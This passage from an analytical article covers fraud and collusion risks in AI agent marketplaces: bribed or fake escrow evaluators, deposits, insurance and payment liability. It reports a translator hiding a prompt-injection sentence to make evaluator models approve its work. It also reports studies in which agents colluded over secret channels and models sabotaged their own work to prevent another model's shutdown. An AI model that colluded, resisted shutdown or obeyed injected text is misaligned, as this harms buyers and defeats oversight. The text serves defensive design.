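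Wang lists collusion among AESP's failure cases and says that detecting it across agents is outside the protocol's "current scope". Detection would need a separate system that looks at reputation or unusual patterns.

Some of AESP's other features could help the colluders. The protocol uses a new address for each transaction, so that outsiders can't easily link a principal's payments. If a supplier paid a kickback the same way, an auditor might not recognise it until someone moved the money to a known wallet. AESP also sends any payment that fails a check to a person for approval. Wang warns that someone who receives 50 requests in half an hour may start approving them without reading carefully. A colluding agent could deliberately trigger that many requests.

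The damage may reach other buyers too. Zhang and colleagues describe discovery systems that rank suppliers by the payments they receive, treating each payment as an endorsement. In such a system, the research agent's orders would help the more expensive supplier rank higher for everyone else.

To detect favouritism, the consultancy has to see the offers its agent turned down, so it should keep every quote, preferably in a log the agent can't edit. If two suppliers offer the same thing at the same price and the agent chooses between them at random, a particular supplier has about a 0.1% chance of getting at least 30 of 40 orders.

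This pattern could still have an innocent explanation. In Microsoft's simulated market, most of the models tested usually accepted the first offer they received, so a supplier with a fast server could win most orders without bribing anyone. The consultancy can test this by shuffling the quotes before the agent sees them. If the agent still chooses the same supplier, the supplier's speed doesn't explain the choice.

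A simple rule can also reduce the value of a kickback. Ordinary code could reject any order that costs over 5% more than the lowest approved quote for the same item. The more expensive supplier could then overcharge by at most $10 on 100 hours, instead of $40. The rule works well for computing time on identical machines, but less well for translations, where a higher price may reflect better work.

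### Four ways to corrupt an evaluator

The evaluator that releases escrow is in the same position as Tirole's engineer. Mao and colleagues describe four ways to corrupt such an evaluator and give a single list of remedies. They match only one remedy, random selection, to a particular attack, but each of the rest also suits some attacks better than others.

The simplest attack is bribery, where the translator privately pays the evaluator to approve a document it should reject. The most direct remedy is a deposit that the evaluator loses if someone proves misconduct. Like a supplier's deposit, it doesn't deter someone who steals the evaluator's key, because the thief can approve anything and the key's owner loses the deposit.

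An attacker can also add many fake evaluators to a pool, so that a platform choosing from it is likely to pick one of them. Mao and colleagues suggest using a committee large enough to tolerate some corrupt members. Such committees typically stay reliable only if fewer than a third of their members are corrupt. When most of the pool is fake, a committee is more likely to fail than a single evaluator. If a pool has 10 honest evaluators and an attacker adds 30 fake ones, a single random choice is corrupt 75% of the time, while a committee of three has a corrupt majority 85% of the time. Requiring a deposit for each evaluator helps by making fake ones expensive.

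In the third attack, one person controls both the translator and the evaluator. Mao and colleagues suggest using sealed hardware to prove that evaluators are independent. But such hardware usually proves which program is running, and one person can run the same honest-looking program on many machines. Monitoring evaluators for unusual approval patterns, which they also suggest, seems more useful here. An evaluator that passes every document from one translator but rejects a fifth of everyone else's should be investigated. But an owner who knows about the monitoring can have the evaluator reject a few of their own translator's documents to make its record look normal.

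The last attack targets the choice of evaluator. On a public blockchain, an attacker may be able to see a platform's transaction assigning an evaluator before it takes effect, and rush in another that inserts a corrupt evaluator. The remedy is a verifiable random function, which produces a random choice and a proof that nobody picked the result. Under *ERC-8183*, the client names the evaluator when it creates the job, so this attack matters mainly on platforms that assign one later.

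There is very little direct evidence for any of the four. For evaluator collusion as a whole, Mao and colleagues list only two sources of direct support, the documents for Virtuals' commerce protocol and the *ERC-8183* proposal. Both describe how escrow is supposed to work, and neither reports a theft. Mao and colleagues mark this category as more speculative than most others in their survey.

Evidence from related systems makes some of the attacks more plausible than others. Fake evaluators are plausible because 59% to 91% of the reviewers in ERC-8004's registries looked like Sybil identities. Common ownership also seems likely, because many wallets already trade with themselves and the *ERC-8183* draft doesn't prevent it. Li and colleagues showed that an attacker can copy a payment and submit it first, which is similar to racing to replace an evaluator. The evidence for bribery comes mostly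 from economic theory and from human inspectors. A careful bribe would leave few traces, so the lack of reported cases isn't very reassuring.

### What a committee of evaluators adds

If a single evaluator has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the consultancy could ask three and follow the majority. When the three are independent, the chance that at least two are corrupt is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

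If the same person owns all three evaluators, the committee adds nothing and the chance stays at 10%. The same is true if all three run on one model and the only danger is a weakness in that model. The translator could hide a sentence in the document that makes the model approve it, and win all three votes without bribing anybody. A deposit from the translator might discourage this, but the evaluators' deposits wouldn't, because the evaluators' owners aren't part of the scheme.

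Most real committees will fall in between. The table includes a case where half the risk is shared. Each evaluator still has a 10% chance of being corrupt, but a common weakness has a 5% chance of corrupting them all at once.

| Source of the 10% risk | 1 evaluator | 3 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 9 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each evaluator | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Half shared | 10% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
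| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When half the risk is shared, adding evaluators cannot bring the chance of a corrupt majority below 5%. Going from three evaluators to nine triples the fees and lowers that chance by less than one percentage point. The consultancy would do better to look for three evaluators with different owners and models.

Using different models may help less than it seems. Mao and colleagues warn that cross-checking between models fails if the models share a weakness, perhaps from biased training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. These were ordinary errors, so the figure doesn't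 show how often a deliberate trick would fool two models at once, but it is a reason not to assume that models from different companies fail independently.

If faults are easy to verify, letting any one evaluator block the payment by proving a fault can work better than a majority vote. The consultancy would pay a bonus to the first evaluator to prove one. A translator whose document has an obvious gap would then have to bribe all three evaluators. With $15 at stake and k at 1.25, it could offer each a benefit of at most $4, so a bonus just above $4 would be enough. If there were only one evaluator, or one person owned all three, the translator would need only one bribe, and the bonus would have to be just above $12.

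Letting any one evaluator reject work suits checks for errors such as missing paragraphs and wrong tariff codes. For matters of taste, a majority vote is safer, because a single evaluator could otherwise block good work.

### Do agents collude without being told to?

In the cases so far, a person decided to cheat, either by offering a kickback or by running both sides of a deal. Agents that colluded on their own would be harder to guard against, because their owners might not know about it.

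In the vending-machine simulations, some models proposed a price cartel when told only to make money. Each of those agents stood to gain from higher prices, whereas a buying agent gains nothing by favouring a supplier unless its instructions or training give it a reason to. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that a buying agent would favour a supplier.

*Colosseum* (2026) comes closer, because its agents are supposed to work together on a shared task. It measured collusion by how far the result fell short of the best the group could have achieved. When some agents had a secret channel, most of the models tested showed some tendency to collude. But agents often planned in their messages to collude and then acted in ways that did little harm to the task.

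An auditor who reads only the messages between the research agent and a supplier might see a plot that never affects an order, while one who checks only the orders might miss a plan that hasn't yet begun. The researchers created the secret channel themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would look for one. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) also found that simulated sellers tended to collude more when they could message each other directly, which is another reason to restrict agents to structured messages.

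Models may also protect each other for reasons unrelated to money. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) placed seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in invented situations where another model was about to be shut down. Some tried to prevent the shutdown without being told to, for example by deliberately introducing errors into their own work. An evaluator that is told a bad verdict would get the translator's agent switched off might therefore judge the translation too leniently. Showing the evaluator only the document and the standard it has to meet should make this less likely.

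An evaluator can favour a supplier without intending to. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models could often recognise text they had written, and that those better at recognising it tended to rate it more highly. If the translator and the evaluator run on the same model, the evaluator may pass weak translations because they read like its own work. The consultancy would lose its $15 just as it would if the evaluator had been bribed, but it would have no payment to trace and nobody to punish. It can reduce the risk by choosing an evaluator that runs on a different model and by having a bilingual person recheck a few approved documents.

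## Deposits, insurance and liability

Even if the consultancy checks translations and chooses its evaluator carefully, some cheating will still get past it. A deposit can make cheating unprofitable, because the supplier forfeits the money if someone proves misconduct. The right size for the deposit depends on how much the supplier could gain by cheating, how likely the consultancy is to catch it, and how much the supplier values future orders.

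### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose the translator handles a batch of notices for the consultancy every week, at a profit of $2 each time. It has promised that a person will check every translation. It could save $30 by skipping that check one week and sending raw machine output.

Let G be the extra gain from cheating once, B the deposit, m the honest profit per period and δ the discount factor. Let q be the probability that someone catches the cheating and proves it. If the translator stays honest, its profits from next week onwards are worth

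δm + δ²m + δ³m + … = δm/(1 − δ)

today. If it cheats, it gains G at once but has a chance q of losing both the deposit and those future profits. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

G ≤ q[B + δm/(1 − δ)], or B ≥ G/q − δm/(1 − δ).

With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, the translator's future trade is worth $38. If the chance of proof is 50%, the deposit has to be at least $30/0.5 − $38 = $22.

| Chance of proving the cheating | Deposit needed if the translator expects future orders | Deposit needed if this is its last week |
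|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | $37.50 |
| 50% | $22 | $60 |
| 25% | $82 | $120 |
| 10% | $262 | $300 |

The size of the deposit depends heavily on q, the chance of detection, which is also the hardest number to estimate. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, puts this chance between 0.33 and 0.67 at one level of checking. Over that range, the translator's deposit would vary from $7 to $53.

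*TAO* (2025), a system for verifying neural-network calculations run by someone else, combines random audits with voluntary challenges. If the checks rarely miss fraud, the chance of detection is roughly the sum of the audit and challenge rates. The consultancy could reach a 50% chance of detection by auditing 30% of batches if its clients reliably exposed bad work in another 20%.

The condition assumes that the translator cares only about its expected profit, that the consultancy stops buying from it after proving misconduct, and that the deposit is still there at that point. It also assumes that nobody punishes an honest supplier by mistake. It covers one week of cheating, but the translator faces the same choice every week, so if cheating once is unprofitable, cheating repeatedly is too.

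*AME* (2026), a framework for crediting contributors in generative AI markets, gives a similar condition. It finds that a large enough loss of future revenue can deter cheating even with a low deposit, as in the table's first row.

### When the evaluator is in on it

The 50% chance of detection means little if it depends on an evaluator that has agreed to split the $30. Only a second, independent audit can then catch the pair. Suppose this happens with probability 0.1, and the evaluator normally makes a profit of 10 cents a week from the consultancy's jobs.

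Let q₂ be the chance that the second audit catches them, and let the subscripts s and e stand for the supplier and the evaluator. Cheating doesn't pay for the pair if

G ≤ q₂[Bₛ + Bₑ + δ(mₛ + mₑ)/(1 − δ)].

Their future trade is worth 0.95 × $2.10/0.05 = $39.90, so their joint deposits must total at least $30/0.1 − $39.90, or about $260, compared with $22 for the translator alone.

This calculation treats the pair as one business. It assumes that they can pay each other freely, that neither betrays the other, and that both lose their deposits and future trade if the audit succeeds. These assumptions fit well if one person secretly owns both. If bribes are risky or awkward to pay, a smaller total of deposits and future trade may be enough to deter collusion.

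Few evaluators would want to supply much of that $260. An evaluator that put up half would lock away $130 to earn $5.20 a year, a 4% return before counting the risk of losing the deposit by mistake. Using the same $130 to cover ten customers would raise the return, but the evaluator could then cheat all ten at once and lose only $130.

The consultancy could audit more often instead. Raising q₂ to 0.3 would cut the joint deposits to about $60. If checking one document is enough to expose a bad batch, and a bilingual reviewer charges $30, the audits would cost an average of $9 a week instead of $3. The extra $6 a week would probably exceed the interest on $200, so deposits are the cheaper deterrent if the suppliers have the money and trust the people who judge them.

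### Cheating after building trust

A deposit that was once large enough may become too small if the gain from cheating grows. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent earns trust over a long period and then cheats when the stakes are highest. The translator could do good work for six months, then cheat when the consultancy sends it an unusually large batch on which cheating would gain it $300. If its normal profit is still $2 a week, the required deposit rises from $22 to $562.

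Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) explain in *Tempting the Agent* why a good reputation doesn't remove this danger. A supplier with a good reputation has more business to lose, but it can also steal more because customers trust it with more money.

In their model, customers entrust the supplier with an amount v. An honest supplier earns a fee of f for each dollar of v. A dishonest one can take a share θ (theta), but it loses a deposit equal to a share κ of v and pays R to start again. Tying up each dollar of deposit costs an honest supplier a. Even if good work costs nothing, cheating brings in more money in the current period when

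[θ − f − κ(1 − a)]v > R.

Suppose a supplier handles $1,000 and can either earn a 10% fee by being honest or steal 80% of the money. Starting again after a theft would cost it $50, and tying up a deposit costs 2 cents on the dollar. The deposit has to reach about $663 before stealing no longer pays more than honesty, and a deposit that size costs an honest supplier about $13 of its $100 fee. This comparison covers only one period, so a supplier that values its future trade would need a smaller deposit.

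A supplier that can come back under a new name has less future profit to lose by cheating. If the translator could abandon its bad record and win back its usual trade after ten weeks, cheating would cost it only about $15 in future profit, and the deposit needed at a 50% chance of proof would rise from $22 to about $45.

The consultancy should therefore recalculate the deposit before placing an unusually large order. If the translator can't afford a larger deposit, the consultancy can split the order into small batches and check each one before sending the next.

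### People a deposit doesn't deter

An outsider who has hijacked the translator faces none of these losses, because the deposit belongs to the owner and the outsider has no future trade to protect. The right-hand side of the condition is therefore zero for the outsider, and raising the deposit from $22 to $22,000 wouldn't change that. A larger deposit could even attract a thief if the stolen key can also withdraw the money, so the owner should require a separate key for withdrawals.

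The deposit still gives the owner a weak reason to prevent a takeover. Suppose better security would cut the yearly risk of a takeover from 2% to 1%. Counting only this customer, the owner stands to lose a $22 deposit and $38 of future trade, so the better security is worth 60 cents a year.

A supplier that is about to close has no future trade to lose, so the deposit has to provide all of the deterrence. The last column of the table gives the amounts. The deposit also has to stay locked until the buyer has had time to check the final job. If the owner can withdraw it on Friday and the consultancy finds the bad translations on Monday, the deposit won't deter bad work, whatever its size.

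Deposits also fail when nobody can prove misconduct, as with a clumsy translation or tacit price-fixing. As q, the probability of proving misconduct, approaches zero, the required deposit grows without limit.

Making forfeiture easier would raise q, but it would also punish more honest suppliers. Suppose a faulty check condemns an honest translator with probability f in any week, and the translator then loses both its deposit and the consultancy's trade. Cheating then raises the translator's weekly risk of that loss by only q − f. *BE-CTDE* (2026), which describes a design in which learning agents post deposits on a blockchain, derives a one-round condition that depends on the same difference.

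If f is 5%, the $22 deposit costs an honest translator an average of $1.10 a week, more than half the weekly profit of $2, and no longer deters cheating. No deposit would both deter cheating and keep the honest translator. Above $40, wrongful forfeitures would cost more on average than the weekly profit, so an honest translator would turn the work down. Even a $40 deposit would deter cheating only for gains up to $18, and the gain here is $30.

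If f is 1%, a deposit of about $35 works and costs an honest translator 35 cents a week. The accuracy of the verdict therefore matters at least as much as the size of the deposit.

### Verifiable agent insurance

Under what Hua and colleagues call verifiable agent insurance, a company that provides an agent deposits money to back a promise to pay customers if the agent breaks certain rules. Despite the name, no insurer pools the risk. The system is meant to automate both the verdict and the payment.

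Suppose the consultancy rents its research agent from an outside operator. The operator could promise that the agent will pay only the three approved suppliers, and never more than $15 at a time. The operator registers a rule that software can test, the settings for that rule (here the list and the limit), and a fixed payout. It then deposits a reserve in a smart contract, which also stores hashes of the rule and settings so that the operator can't quietly change them. An operator can also promise that an agent won't take destructive actions without permission, act outside a set scope, send data to the wrong recipients, or exceed a limit on the number or total value of its actions.

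The evidence comes from software that records each tool the agent uses, the instructions it gives the tool, the result, and any approval from the user. Before each action, the software signs a hash of the planned action and sends it to the user. It signs another hash after recording the result. It also writes hashes to the blockchain, by default after ten records or 30 seconds. The operator keeps the full record, but if anything these hashes cover were changed, the record would no longer match them.

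A user who thinks an agent broke a promise files a claim and posts a bond. The operator has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. The user receives the payout and gets the bond back if the agent broke the rule, if the operator sends nothing, or if the record doesn't match the hashes. If the agent kept the promise, the operator gets the bond. A payout doesn't always mean the agent misbehaved, since the operator may have lost the records.

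Hua and colleagues tested the detection step on three sets of tasks. AgentDojo attacks agents with injected instructions, τ³-bench simulates airline and retail customer service, and ClawsBench covers office work.

| Tasks tested by Hua and colleagues | Runs with a violation | Caught with the original records | Caught with more structured records | False alarms with the original records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
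| AgentDojo | 427 | 93% | Not tested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 18% | 60% | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 64% | 80%, using AgentDojo's original results | 20 of 298 |

The system did badly on customer service because those agents often received permission in ordinary conversation, which the rules couldn't process. Detection improved when agents had to record permission in a fixed format. In a similar case, the system raised a false alarm when an agent emailed hotel details to the user's wife, as the user had asked, because her address was in the request but not on the structured list.

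These percentages are somewhat uncertain because three language models labeled which τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs contained violations, and their majority verdict matched the human reviewers' on 51 of 60 sampled runs. The test also measured whether the verifier could find a violation in the record, which only helps if the user files a claim. The system is cheap, though, with blockchain fees of less than a cent per session.

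The verdict doesn't depend on who was to blame, which is an advantage over an ordinary deterrent. If an injected instruction leads the research agent to pay a stranger, the agent has broken the promise and the consultancy can collect. But the payout is fixed in advance and may be much smaller than the loss. If an outsider controls the operator's servers, the records may also be false from the start. Hua and colleagues assume nobody has altered the recording software and leave stronger attacks to future work.

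A dishonest operator could also drain the reserve by making its own agent break a promise in sessions it runs for itself, then claiming the payouts before real customers do. Customers can look up the reserve before they start, but it may be empty by the time they file a claim. The system handles only rules that software can test, so it can't decide whether a $15 translation is any good.

### Repairing the damage first

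Some damage can be partly undone. If the computing supplier's agent deletes the consultancy's files by mistake, a backup may restore most of them. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a system called Recourse for such accidents.

Before its agent acts, the supplier agrees to a recovery method and a formula for compensation. It also locks up a deposit large enough to cover the largest possible payout on the job plus any claims still open. After an accident, the recovery runs first, and the deposit pays only for the damage that remains. Signed receipts record what the agent did and how much the recovery restored. Anyone can challenge a claim within a set period, and unclear cases go to arbitration.

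In a simulated database test, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permissions and local recovery alone. An escrow run by a trusted company paid out the same amounts, so the blockchain adds protection only if the buyer doesn't trust whoever holds the money. Recourse excludes irreversible transfers and leaked data, so it would cover the deleted files but not USDC that the research agent had sent to a thief.

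The challenge period works only if someone has a reason to check claims. Let b be the bond behind a claim, γb (gamma times b) the bond that a challenger posts, and c the cost of checking. A challenger profits on average only if the chance that the claim is false exceeds

(γ + c/b)/(1 + γ).

With two $20 bonds and a $1 check, a challenge is profitable on average only if the claim is more than 52.5% likely to be false. If the check requires a $30 review by a bilingual reader, that threshold rises to 125%, so nobody would profit from a challenge even if the claim were certainly false. Small jobs that are expensive to check may therefore go unchecked unless someone pays a reviewer directly.

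### What an insurer can add

Ordinary insurance can compensate the victim of a takeover even if it does not deter the thief. The freight broker in the earlier example, which had 20 suppliers and daily caps, lost an average of $240 a year to takeovers. If takeovers happen independently, an insurer could cover 1,000 such brokers for about $240,000 a year plus its costs.

But if all their suppliers use the same software package, the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $12 million in the year an outsider took control of the package. A payout that large could bankrupt a small insurer, so the insurer needs to know which software the suppliers share as well as how careful each one is.

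*Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes how an insurer could join an escrow arrangement. The insurer reviews the job, sets a premium and may require the supplier to lock up collateral. When the job ends, an evaluator decides whether the supplier is paid and gets its collateral back, and whether the buyer has a claim. This gives a corrupt evaluator more power, because one false approval could release the fee, return the collateral and block the insurance claim.

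Most insurers haven't priced such risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that the vast majority of AI-agent risk falls under "silent coverage", meaning older cyber and liability policies that may cover an agent's mistakes even though the premiums don't account for them. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A consultancy that relies on silent coverage may not learn what its policy covers until after a loss, so it should ask its insurer in advance whether payments made by its agent are covered.

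### Who bears the loss under US law

Without insurance, the consultancy has to find someone legally responsible for the loss. Current US payment law often leaves the loss with the customer who gave the agent access, although the law was not written for AI agents. A law firm's alert on the legal-publishing site Mondaq sets out the main rules.

| Payment | US rule | What happens if an agent makes an unwanted payment |
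|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a consumer's bank account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | The law presumes that the consumer authorised the payment if they gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions |
| Consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | The payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. The consumer can still dispute goods or services that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears that loss |
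| Business payment order or wire transfer | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | The customer generally bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

The consultancy is a business, so the last row would cover its bank transfers. When it pays in USDC from its own wallet, no bank or card issuer handles the payment, and under these rules it has no obvious party to ask for a refund.

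The consultancy permitted payments to the approved supplier's address, so authorisation is not really in dispute if that supplier is hijacked. The consultancy's claim would be against the supplier's owner for failing to deliver, and the result would depend largely on their contract. The contract should therefore specify who bears the loss if an outsider takes over the supplier, and give the consultancy access to the supplier's logs.

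Another article on Mondaq explains why those logs matter. A disputed payment could come from a legitimate agent that misread its instructions, a compromised agent following a criminal's instructions, or a criminal's agent impersonating a legitimate one. The legal outcome could differ in each case, but the three may look alike at first.

The law is least settled when a customer blames the company that provides the buying agent. The Mondaq alert gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within the customer's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious, unwritten condition. Courts would have to decide each case on its facts.

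Card-network rules add duties but don't resolve that dispute. Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the customer's instructions, enforce the limits the customer sets and keep detailed records. A company that follows these rules will probably avoid network fines, but customers can still sue it for exceeding the authority they gave it. Large merchants can shift the risk to the payment platform by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

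The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to cover a large loss. Hua and colleagues point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A consultancy that pays $50 a month for a model could recover at most $600 under the cap.

*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain-based economy of AI agents, recommends making an agent's owner liable at first, then gradually relying more on insurance and the agent's own deposit. It argues that permanent full liability would lead owners to control their agents too tightly, but that control mostly benefits buyers. If the owner were no longer liable, the buyer would bear any loss above the deposit and the insurance limit, and the owner could start again under a new name.

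### Australia and the division of duties

In January 2026, Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia, which lets agents make purchases with Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards, according to Reid and colleagues. The merchant and both banks can see that an agent made the payment. This helps establish what happened, but it doesn't determine who pays for a mistake.

Australia's ePayments Code covers many consumer payments. Like the US rules, it doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if someone made it with the account holder's knowledge and consent. It is unclear how this applies to an agent that had general permission to shop but bought the wrong thing. The code excludes facilities designed and set up mainly for business, so a firm like the consultancy would usually have to rely on its contracts.

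In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues set out who can prevent or contain each problem when several organisations share a market. They leave questions of legal liability to lawyers and regulators.

| Problem | Organisation that runs an agent | Shared agreement | Market infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases the principal didn't want | Have a person review consequential actions | Define terms such as "place order" and "authorise payment" | Make both agents confirm the terms, and allow time before the deal becomes final |
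| Bad-faith dealing | Require the principal's approval for irreversible or high-value commitments | Set standards of conduct, name arbitrators and specify what counts as evidence | Record past conduct and provide ways to make binding promises |
| Collusion | Use structured messages and monitor its own agents | Make those controls compulsory and require members to share monitoring data | Look for suspicious patterns across the whole market |
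| Tracing the cause of a loss | Sign a record of what its agents did | Bind members to common rules for keeping records | Link agents to verified principals and keep a log that nobody can secretly alter |

Rules against collusion need to be compulsory because the organisation that runs a colluding agent usually profits from the collusion. But the report doesn't examine cases where an organisation's owner deliberately breaks the shared rules. Its division of duties therefore works better for careless or malfunctioning agents than for a dishonest supplier, which might sign false records or leave its own agents unmonitored.

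An open market has no shared agreement to enforce these duties. Each organisation can set its own limits and treat unknown agents as untrustworthy, but nobody can force the others to keep records or join an investigation. An operator that could stop a spreading failure might hesitate because it is unclear, as Reid and colleagues found, what legal protection it would have if honest businesses lost money during the shutdown.
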